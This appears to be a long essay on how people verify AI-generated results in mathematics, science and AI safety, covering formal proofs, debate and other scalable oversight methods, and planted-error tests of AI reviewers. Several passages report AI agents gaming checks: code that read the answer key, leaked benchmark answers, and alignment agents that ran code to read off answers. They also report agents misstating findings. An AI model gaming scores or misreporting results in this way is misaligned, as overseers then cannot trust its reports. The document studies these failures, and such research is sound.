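OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture shows how quickly a new result can now reach the proof-checking stage. The conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, says that extreme focusing of waves lasts only briefly, so at a typical moment the waves are much less focused than in the worst case. The journalist Yang Liang (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* ("OpenAI announces three major scientific breakthroughs") that three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model used a new auxiliary equation to prove the conjecture in every dimension. It also settled two other central problems that follow from the conjecture.

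OpenAI obtained the proof on October 18, 2026, and had a Lean version the next day. Mathematicians could therefore study the argument without first deciding whether to believe the company, but they had to confirm that the Lean statement measures focusing as Sogge did and covers all the cases in his conjecture.

The same announcement included a physics result that was harder to check. OpenAI's model had produced a mathematical proof that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together, exists as a rigorous theory. Yang reports that the mathematics and computer science results had passed Lean, while experts including a Nobel laureate were still reviewing the physics proof.

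Axiom Math used Lean on the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that mathematicians already accepted. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the original proof as about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. In 24 days, the company's staff and dozens of AI agents turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean.

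The work exposed many errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints, but 34 were serious enough for Axiom to call them noteworthy. The worst concerned the unbalanced group theorem, which helps show that the list is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof published in 1986 relied on an assertion that Axiom disproved with counterexamples. The theorem is true, but Axiom had to find a new proof.

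Careful readers can make individual articles very reliable and still leave errors in a proof of this size. If each of 500 articles had a 99 percent chance of containing no serious error, the chance that all of them were sound would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than one percent. A proof checker isn't subject to fatigue, so the length of a proof matters much less. According to the project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, 2026), Lean's kernel checked every logical step.

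The statement of this theorem takes more work to check than the nine lines about the zeta function. Under the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. A reader has to confirm that the definitions of all these groups are right. If a file defined a sporadic group as any finite simple group outside the 18 families, the theorem would be true by definition, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. The definitions are not easy to read either. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, so nobody can define it by listing them.

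### Checking an argument by rewriting it

When a proof has no formal version, people have to read it. A recent example concerns minimum spanning trees. For an engineer connecting towns by cable, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of possible links that connects every town, given the cost of each link. For decades, computer scientists had wanted to know whether a program that makes no random choices could always find one in linear time, meaning that the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of possible links.

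On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that does this. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed their paper that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the argument.

For any single network, the algorithm's answer is easy to check. A tree is the cheapest if every unused link costs at least as much as each link on the path that already joins the same two towns. But the claim covers all networks, so running the algorithm would not have been enough to verify it.

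The claim about speed is even harder to test by experiment. In 2000 the computer scientist Bernard Chazelle published an algorithm that is almost linear. Its number of steps is proportional to the number of links multiplied by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network a computer could store. Timing such an algorithm could not distinguish it from a truly linear one, so only a proof could settle the claim.

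Rewriting a proof is a stricter test than reading it, because a reader can accept a step that sounds plausible, but someone who rewrites the step has to say why it is true. Removing unnecessary steps also leaves fewer places where an error could go unnoticed, and makes the proof easier for the next person to check.

Mathematicians did the same with another of OpenAI's October results, a proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of prime numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that within a month they had posted a series of ever simpler versions, the shortest of which was a three-page proof by Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate.

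AI helped with much of this rewriting. Ben Green of the University of Oxford used conversations with OpenAI's Astra model to find a version that Terence Tao called "particularly elegant", and he claimed no human originality. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales told Quanta Magazine that he asks an AI to explain the main ideas and then tries to fill in the details himself. Filling in the details is important for verification because an AI's explanation of a proof can repeat the proof's mistakes.

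When people rewrite, they may still carry an error from the old version into the new one, and experts can overlook an error for a long time, as they did with the unbalanced group theorem. Rewriting also takes time from the few people who know the subject well enough to do it.

### Why no observation can prove a fitted law

People can often refute a fitted law, such as the ones BACON proposed, with little work, but no amount of data can prove it. Galileo's law of falling bodies applies to every fall, including those nobody has timed. One reliable exception would refute it as a universal law, and timing a fall takes seconds. But however many falls agree with the law, other formulas will fit them too, just as a quadratic fitted BACON's three invented planets.

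Take Galileo's law in metres, D = 4.9T², and the six times in the falling-body table, from 0.1 to 0.6 seconds. The following formula gives the same distances at all six times:

D = 4.9T² + 100(T − 0.1)(T − 0.2)(T − 0.3)(T − 0.4)(T − 0.5)(T − 0.6)

At each measured time, one of the brackets is zero, so the extra term disappears. Between the measured times, the two formulas differ by at most two millimetres, but after a full second the first gives 4.9 metres and the second 10.9. One more measurement would rule out the second formula, but anyone could then add a bracket for that measurement too. People have good reasons to prefer Galileo's version, which is simpler and agrees with the rest of mechanics, but those reasons don't prove it.

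Refuting a law can also be difficult, because people have to work out whether a prediction failed because of the law, the measurement or an assumption about the circumstances. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's law of gravitation predicted. Astronomers kept the law, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they looked for another planet but found none, and this time the law was wrong.

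### Who checked the robot's new materials?

Other claims need a new experiment, which is much harder to run in some fields than in others. Zitnik and colleagues (2026) write in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a program can often test a candidate solution in mathematics immediately, while each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

*AI做出的科学发现，谁来证明它是对的？* ("When AI makes a scientific discovery, who proves it is right?") (DeepTech, 2026) records a discussion at a conference in Shanghai in September 2026, where four Chinese researchers compared the cost and speed of testing in different fields. Zhang Shuyi of Tsinghua University said that proteins are relatively cheap to test, because changing one only requires rewriting its DNA sequence, and a small tube can hold around ten billion variants. Changing one part of a small drug molecule, by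 contrast, may force chemists to redesign the whole process for making it. Xie Tong, who works on materials, used to make eight samples a week and can now make more than 250 a day. For materials used inside a nuclear reactor, a single radiation test takes years.

Faster experiments don't help if the analysis is wrong. In late 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Nature* on the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic compounds. In 17 days of continuous work, it had apparently made 41 of 58 target compounds.

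AI systems were involved at almost every stage. The targets came from a materials database and stability calculations by Google DeepMind. A model trained on published papers proposed the recipes. The laboratory used X-ray diffraction to find out what the robots had made. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on how their atoms are arranged, so each compound produces a characteristic pattern. One program identified the compound from its pattern, and another confirmed the result by fitting a theoretical pattern to the measured one.

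Leeman and colleagues at University College London and Princeton University examined the same patterns and published a critique in *PRX Energy* in March 2024. According to DeepTech, their two main objections were that many of the automated fits were poor and that the analysis had ignored disorder. Two metals might occupy separate positions in an ordered crystal but share the same positions at random in a disordered one. The two versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns, so a program that models only the ordered version may report a new compound when the robots have made a known disordered one. The critics concluded that almost none of the products were new materials.

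The dispute lasted more than two years. In early 2026 the A-Lab team corrected its paper, removing the cases that did not hold up when people analysed them by hand. It also redefined "new" to mean new to the prediction platform, but not necessarily to science.

The original report combined two claims: that the A-Lab had made a certain compound, which can be checked against its X-ray patterns, and that the compound was new, which can be checked against the scientific literature. Because Leeman and colleagues had the patterns, they could challenge both claims without making anything themselves. Publishing the raw data made it much easier to check part of a claim based on expensive experiments, and the critique appeared within a few months of the original paper.

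Xie concluded that if one AI system both generates the candidates and judges the results, its blind spots will affect both stages. He recommends setting the standard for success before the experiment, using a separate model to judge the results, and repeating the work in other laboratories. His group is running the same set of chemistry experiments with laboratories in five countries to find out whether failures come from the model or from local conditions.

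Where tests are very expensive, researchers can use cheaper ones first. Zhang Hongliang of Fudan University uses calculations to narrow about ten thousand candidate reactor materials to a few hundred. Quick experiments under ordinary conditions then narrow these to between a few dozen and a hundred, and only those are tested under extreme conditions. This screening saves years of work, but any good material it rejects never reaches the final test.

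### A claim that takes years to check

Insilico Medicine used AI to help find rentosertib, its drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. On September 9, 2026, the company gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a regulator decides on approval. According to the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

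AI can do little to shorten the central part of such a trial, because the disease progresses slowly and varies between patients. Suppose that a drug preserves 50 millilitres of lung capacity over a year, and that the yearly change in capacity has a standard deviation of about 250 millilitres across patients. A trial would need about 390 patients on the drug and 390 on a placebo to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of significance. With 20 patients in each group, differences between individuals would usually hide the effect.

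A trial also tests a narrower claim than people may want. It can show that the drug helped patients like those in the trial, at that dose and for that long. It may miss a side effect in one patient in ten thousand. Doctors still have to judge how far the result applies to older or sicker patients.

### Is a checked result knowledge if nobody understands it?

Some mathematicians think checking results is the wrong goal. In September 2026 Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they argue that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is the real goal, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

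Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign that someone had developed ideas that were useful elsewhere, because people could rarely solve one without them. When a system produces a correct proof without explaining its ideas, the problem no longer motivates anyone to develop such ideas, and the proof may not provide them.

Huiberts argues in *Community and Company* that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain the proof, say which steps are new, and improve on poor explanations of earlier ideas. In her view, OpenAI does none of this, and by publishing first it also prevents the experts who use its models from doing it properly. OpenAI has partly conceded the point. Its announcement of the local smoothing proof, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, describes the manuscripts as "raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organize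 groups to understand the results.

There is a strong case, however, that a checked result is knowledge even before anyone understands the proof. Mathematicians routinely rely on theorems whose proofs they have never read, and probably few have read all 15,000 pages of the classification of finite simple groups. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. Nobody has found a proof short enough to check by hand, but few mathematicians doubt the theorem.

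A checked result can also matter immediately. Another of OpenAI's October results disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed assumption about how much computing time certain problems require. Yang reports that hundreds of papers had used it to argue that various tasks have no fast algorithm. Researchers who rely on those papers need to know the assumption is false, and a Lean proof is a good enough reason to stop using it, even if they can't follow the argument.

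The medallists do not dispute that such results are true. Their main concern is what mathematics is for, so the opposing case doesn't address it. The three-page proof about Landau–Siegel zeros suggests that understanding can sometimes follow a result quickly. But people had to do that work after the company had taken credit for solving the problem, and mathematicians may not do it for hundreds of less famous results.

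People deciding whether to rely on a claim need to understand it less in mathematics than in the empirical sciences. A theorem states the conditions under which it holds, so people can use it safely without following the proof. A fitted law or a predicted material comes with no guarantee of when it holds, so Zhang Hongliang will not test a model's prediction about a reactor material unless the model also gives its uncertainty and the range of temperatures, stresses and radiation doses for which the prediction should hold.

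## Can reviewers judge results they could not have produced?

Reviewers can sometimes judge a result they could not have produced, mainly when someone reduces it to a fact the reviewers can check themselves. A proof checker verifies formal proofs automatically, but most scientific claims have no such check, so a person or another AI system has to judge them. In recent tests, AI assistance raised people's accuracy only modestly, and the best AI reviewers missed about 20 to 30 percent of the errors testers planted.

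Reviewing is also becoming the slow step in research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes agents that wrote research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of mathematics and physical science within weeks. The researchers who ran them estimated that a full review would take months.

### How scalable oversight works

Scalable oversight is a group of methods that help people judge AI work they could not have produced. The simplest is to split a claim into parts that are easier to check. FIND's formula for a planet's mass, described earlier, raises at least four questions. Did anyone calculate the data from the formula? How many formulas did the program try? Does the formula fit the small planets as well as the large ones? Does it predict the masses of planets that were not in the table? A reviewer can answer the third question without repeating the program's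 search, by using the formula to calculate the mass of Venus. The result is thousands of times too small.

A reviewer can also use a second model to criticise the result, and can check its objections without having to trust it. If a critic had flagged that the quantity A cancels out of Xia and Zhang's heat-flow equation, a reviewer could easily have confirmed it. But a critic finding no errors is weak evidence that a result is sound, and false objections waste the reviewer's time.

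In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Each looks for mistakes in the other's argument. Ideally, they narrow their disagreement until it depends on one small fact that the judge can check.

Suppose one model defends Kepler's third law and the other defends a quadratic curve that passes exactly through the Earth, Jupiter and Saturn, much as one fitted BACON's three invented planets. The debate might go like this:

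1. Both models show that their formulas give the right periods for the three planets, so the reviewer can't choose between them on this evidence.
2. Kepler's defender objects that a quadratic has three adjustable constants and can fit any three planets. The opponent replies that a true law could have three constants. The reviewer may not know how much weight to give either argument.
3. Kepler's defender asks what each formula predicts for Neptune, which is 30.07 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Kepler's law gives a period of 165 years and the quadratic gives 201. The models check each other's arithmetic and agree on both numbers.
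4. The reviewer looks up Neptune's period, which is 165 years.

The reviewer rejected the quadratic without searching for formulas or knowing any astronomy, though this did not prove Kepler's law. But the method depended on a debater who knew where the formulas differ, and on an existing measurement of Neptune's period. If both models had accepted distances calculated from Kepler's law, neither would have raised the problem.

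People can also make mistakes when they carry out a check, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on two rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. If these rates are 10 and 5 percent, a false claim gets through one check at most 15 percent of the time, and through three independent checks about 0.3 percent of the time. But if the same model suggests all three checks, they may share a weakness, and doing all three could be little better than doing one.

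### How much does debate help?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested debate and related methods on 507 people. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a debate, two copies of the model each wrote three short arguments. In the comparison condition, a single copy, acting as an adviser, argued for a statement the researchers had assigned to it, which could be the false one.

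| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then group discussion | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Judges improved after reading a debate, but not with the help of a single adviser. The debate group's final score was 57.6 percent, only moderately better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, while the single-adviser group's was 48.8 percent. These final scores are probably a fairer comparison than the size of the gain, because the debate group started ten points lower and part of its improvement may only reflect an unlucky start.

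Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which had already reached 63.0 percent among the participants after the debate. Voting worked better than discussion. Confidence also helped identify correct judgments. Of the judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75 percent were right, but this confident group made up only 28 percent of the sample. An overseer could use debate to settle cases where judges are confident and send the rest to experts.

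Debate was less reliable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. When Carro and colleagues made three copies of the same model reach a consensus through discussion, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view, and did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Panels of seven judges built from different models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. An overseer who wants several AI opinions should therefore use different models and collect their votes separately.

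Earlier results were mixed too. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see, but otherwise it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Debaters trained to win can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

Models may not need to compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has them work together to find the simple, checkable point on which their disagreement depends, like Neptune's period in the example. This improved judges' accuracy by 12.9 percent on average and by up to 27.5 percent in some conditions.

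It is unclear how well any of this will work on much stronger systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four kinds of oversight contest. Debate had the highest success rate, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Testing reviewers with known answers

Rediscovery can test reviewers as well as discovery programs. A tester collects true results that the reviewers can't already know, because they are unpublished or appeared after an AI reviewer's training ended. The tester writes each one up as a report, makes copies with planted errors, and mixes the two sets. The reviewers then accept or reject each report without knowing which set it came from.

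Anyone testing a reviewer has to count both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. Suppose a reviewer rejects 70 percent of flawed reports and 10 percent of sound ones. If 20 of 100 reports are flawed, the reviewer accepts 6 flawed and 72 sound reports, so about 8 percent of the accepted reports are flawed. If 50 are flawed, the reviewer accepts 15 flawed and 45 sound reports, so 25 percent of those accepted are flawed. An overseer deciding how far to trust an accepted report needs both error rates and an estimate of the share of submitted reports that are flawed.

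Several groups have run part of this test on AI reviewers by planting errors in scientific papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted errors in 30 preprints that were newer than the models' training data (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026). The errors involved mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency, and ranged from subtle to blatant. They also gave the reviewers an unaltered copy of each paper. Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026). Nguyen, Hao and colleagues covered eight fields, from econometrics to genomics (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 2026).

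| Test | Papers | Caught by the best system | Caught by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in astrophysics | 70.6% | – |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in machine learning | 81.1% | – |
| Litvak | 10 in psychology | 71% | 93% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight fields | 71.6% | 83.3% |

The last column shows that different systems miss different errors, so using several is worthwhile, though each also adds false alarms. In Litvak's test, the best system made 512 comments on ten papers and caught 71 planted errors, or about one for every seven comments. Some of the other comments may have identified real flaws in the original papers, but he did not check. When Nguyen and colleagues offered their reviewer to the public, users liked more comments than they disliked, and complained mostly about false alarms and trivial points.

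Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms and found that, for most systems, fewer than 10 percent of the comments on unaltered papers were clearly wrong. Comments about mathematics were wrong much more often, at 30 percent in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. These figures don't give the rate of wrong rejections, because the systems listed problems instead of accepting or rejecting papers. AI judges also did most of the scoring, and a person checked the detection results for only one paper.

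Missing information was especially hard to notice. The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all deletions. In one of them, he removed a paper's statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported all their measures and exclusions. Missing such deletions is a serious problem for AI-generated science because a missing list of failed runs can make a chance result look convincing.

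Planted errors may also differ from the ones that occur naturally. Schaffer's test of BACON could supply natural errors, because the program proposed almost as many wrong formulas as right ones, and the wrong ones fit the data well enough for the program to accept them. A tester could show reviewers the right and wrong formulas with the data, hide the physicist's answer, and see whether the reviewers can tell which formulas to believe. The tester would have to check that AI reviewers did not remember the original papers.

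### Reading the paper or running the code

A reviewer who runs code can catch errors that are hard to see in the text. In the astrophysics test by Zubeldia and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79 percent of numerical errors by reading alone and 91 percent when it could also write and run programs. For mathematical errors, the figure rose from 55 to 71 percent.

Giving a reviewer tools wasn't enough, however. When its instructions were a one-sentence request for a referee report, the same system wrote no programs and caught 29 percent of all the errors, compared with 61 percent when it had detailed instructions. Even with the detailed instructions, it never opened the papers an article cited. A system that had to open them caught 47 percent of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27 percent for the next-best system.

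*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and 41 co-authors, describes a much larger study in which agents reviewed one another. It appeared on November 19, 2026, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 036*. Its authors come from alphaXiv, a website for sharing and discussing papers, and from universities including MIT and Stanford. The figures below are from Maier's (2026) summary, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

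Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories produced 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most studies involved training or examining small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Some of its referees read only a paper's text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. If an objection counts as a rejection, these referees judged 17 of 32 drafts correctly, about what a coin toss would give. The journal's editor, also an agent, concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

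The editor did better by reading code. When the referees were unavailable, it took 15 minutes or less to find that the code in three submissions did not match their claims. One program looked up the answer key, one gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own study and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from the reported 91.7 percent to 64.6 percent and the result was no longer statistically significant, so the agent withdrew the paper.

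A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned a study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees therefore raised many useful suspicions but were poor at judging which ones mattered, and the editor had to run the code to find out.

The reviewers who used code and those who read only text did not all judge the same papers, so the comparison isn't controlled. Running code may also help less in other fields. In biology, for example, reviewers can use it to check the analysis but not to tell whether somebody contaminated a sample. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) still supports the general point, concluding that an AI reviewer of finished papers can't be trusted on its own and that reviewers with access to the underlying files find further kinds of failure.

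Agents also misinterpreted the results of code they had run. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 percent presented this as proof of no effect. Agents also mistook faults in their equipment for discoveries. One plotted thousands of errors caused by a limit on requests to a server and described them as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

#### Few new ideas

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's but contained far fewer new concepts. The finding about rigour needs qualifying because, as Maier explains, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, and the scores came from two AI judges that read only the text. The study itself had found such judges unreliable.

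The evidence on new ideas is stronger. The largest group of the agents' studies concerned continual learning, or teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. The researchers compared 125 of these studies with 166 papers by people. Only 20 percent of the agents' studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem, compared with 90 percent of the human papers, and 11 percent proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one, compared with 76 percent. Part of the gap comes from selection, because all the human papers came from major conferences, which tend to favour new ideas. A comparison with ordinary human preprints on the same subject would be fairer.

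### When the research is about AI safety

Reviewers' mistakes are most dangerous when people rely on a result before an experiment can expose the error. For example, a company might use AI-generated safety research to decide that its next model is safe to release. If the research is wrong, the first clear evidence could be harm that the model causes.

Anthropic is more optimistic. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weak one as its teacher. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A method's score is the fraction of the performance gap between the two models that it closes. If the teacher gets 60 percent of answers right and the strong model could reach 80 percent with perfect teaching, a method that brings the strong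 model to 75 percent scores 0.75.

Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic suggests that agents may make up for poor judgment about which ideas are promising by testing many of them, which would make evaluating results the hard part of safety research.

The same study shows why evaluation is hard. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had seen, but it did not significantly improve Claude Sonnet 4 when Anthropic tried it with its usual training system. Some agents also gamed the score. One was supposed to train the strong model to predict whether a piece of code was correct, but found it could run the code and read off the answer. These attempts would have counted as successes if judged by score alone, but Anthropic caught and disqualified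 them.

The cautious position comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Irving, who proposed debate, is a co-author.

Their main concern is tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding what an honesty test reveals about how a model will behave after release. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and training removes 90 of the obvious errors and 10 of the subtle ones. The total has halved, but a reviewer who catches only obvious errors now finds 10 percent of all errors instead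 of 50 percent. A reviewer's score on planted errors could therefore overstate how many of the agent's own errors the reviewer would catch, because training hasn't filtered out the planted errors that are easy to notice.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn about combining results that share a weakness. Ten papers might each conclude that a model is safe, each with a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, there is a 10 percent chance that they all lose their support. Splitting the question into parts or debating each paper doesn't solve this, because somebody still has to judge how the papers depend on one another. Shared errors are more likely when agents are built on the same model.

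Anthropic responded in August 2026 by choosing problems whose solutions could be tested on a benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that try to correct known faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In an early trial, an agent trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model scored close to the released model on safety. The study measured ten faults and cautions that its finding does not directly apply to a model's overall safety.

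This is good evidence that agents can do useful safety research when the goal is measurable. The work avoids the problem that worries Bowkis and colleagues but doesn't solve it, because people still have to decide whether good scores on ten known faults mean that a model will behave well in situations nobody tested. Fitted laws can also fail outside their data, but an error in a law of planetary motion can safely go uncorrected until astronomers observe another planet, while a company may release a model before anyone finds a case where it behaves badly.

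Bowkis and colleagues propose testing reviewers on this harder kind of judgment. In one test, agents would continue or reproduce completed research that is too recent for them to have learned the outcome. In another, one team would ask an agent to hide errors in a collection of safety papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI help. These errors would be designed to get past the reviewers, unlike those in most planted-error tests.

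## What should be done with claims nobody can reproduce?

Before dismissing a claim that nobody can reproduce, people should find out why, because each reason calls for a different remedy. The table lists the five main reasons.

| Reason | Case | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is too long to follow | The 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture | A formal proof |
| Few people can pay to repeat the work | The search for the Higgs boson | Two independent teams from the start |
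| The model is closed or retired | Studies that used OpenAI's Codex | An archived model |
| Every run gives a different result | Long searches by AI agents | Many runs, or a direct test of the result |
| Somebody withholds the evidence | An outside assessment of research at Anthropic | Access for auditors |

A claim can be impossible to reproduce for more than one reason. In the dispute over Anthropic's enzyme finding, for example, Mestre's evidence was private, and the agents might not have noticed the repeats in a second run.

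### Results that outlast their discovery

People can sometimes verify a result even if nobody can repeat its discovery. Srinivasa Ramanujan, who died in 1920, filled his notebooks with more than 3,000 formulas, mostly without proofs. Nobody can repeat the way he found them, but Bruce Berndt and other mathematicians later proved nearly all of them. Similarly, anyone could still confirm the factors of RSA-896 by multiplying them, even if Anthropic deleted Claude and every log of its work.

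A claim about how a system made a discovery is harder to verify than the discovery itself, because it concerns one past event and checking it requires the system or a record of what it did. When Lenat published his work on AM, nobody doubted the facts about prime numbers, but his explanation of how AM reached them depended on code and logs that few people had seen.

Announcements often combine a claim about the world, such as that a pattern exists, with a claim about the AI system, such as that it found the pattern with little help. An overseer can accept the pattern after testing it on new data and still leave open how much credit the system deserves.

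### A proof that twelve referees could not certify

In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that nobody can pack equal balls more tightly than a grocer stacks oranges, an arrangement that fills about 74 percent of the space. The mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. He reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to about 5,000 cases, then had a computer solve around 100,000 optimization problems to rule out anything denser. The proof came to about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

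The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees. After four years, the head of the panel reported that the referees were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations and had no energy left to continue. The journal still published the written part in 2005.

Anyone could have rerun Hales's programs, but any bug would have affected the rerun too. Hales wanted stronger evidence, so in 2003 he started a project to turn the whole argument into a formal proof. He and 21 colleagues finished it in August 2014. They found errors in the original text but could repair all of them.

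AI agents can now write formal proofs much faster, as Axiom's work on finite simple groups showed. But these proofs can't help with claims that depend on measurements.

### When few people can pay for a second attempt

Some experiments are too expensive for a sceptic to repeat. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI will make this problem worse. As the cost of producing a hypothesis falls towards zero, more hypotheses will compete for the same laboratories, patients and particle accelerators. The paper cites an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing one new drug to market, and notes that the cost of developing a drug has roughly doubled every nine years.

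Particle physicists deal with this by budgeting for replication from the start. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva has two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, which different teams designed with different magnets and different ways of measuring energy. On July 4, 2012, both teams announced a new particle of about the same mass, which turned out to be the Higgs boson. Nobody outside the laboratory could have repeated the experiment, but each team had in effect replicated the other's result.

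A second team with its own detector can catch a false result. In April 2011, the team running the CDF detector at Fermilab, near Chicago, reported a bump in its data that might have been an unknown particle. Two months later, the team running another Fermilab detector, DZero, looked for the bump in its own data and did not find it. The CDF team eventually traced the bump mainly to how it had calibrated its measurements and estimated the background.

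Two teams can still share a mistake or be unlucky together. In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected at about the same energy. Theorists wrote around 500 papers about the possible particle. By August 2016 the teams had several times as much data, and the excess had disappeared. Both teams had looked at many energies, and the matching excesses arose by chance, without an obvious error by either team.

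An AI company could reserve part of a large project's budget for a second team to try to reproduce the results. That team should use a different model and write its own analysis code, which would make the two teams less likely to share a blind spot. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) suggests that funders pay for independent reimplementations and for replications designed to expose errors. It adds that many institutions currently reward the opposite.

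### Models that change or disappear

In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a model that writes computer code. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that around 100 papers had used it. Without access to the model, nobody could have repeated the experiments in those papers. After researchers complained, OpenAI let them keep using Codex through a special programme.

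A model can also change while keeping its name. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6 percent of the time and the June version 2.4 percent. Kapoor and Narayanan noticed that all 500 numbers were prime. The March version almost always answered yes and the June version almost always answered no, so neither score measured the ability to recognize primes. Other people could work this out because both versions were still available. If OpenAI had already deleted the March version, the published scores would have looked like evidence that GPT-4 had become much worse at the task.

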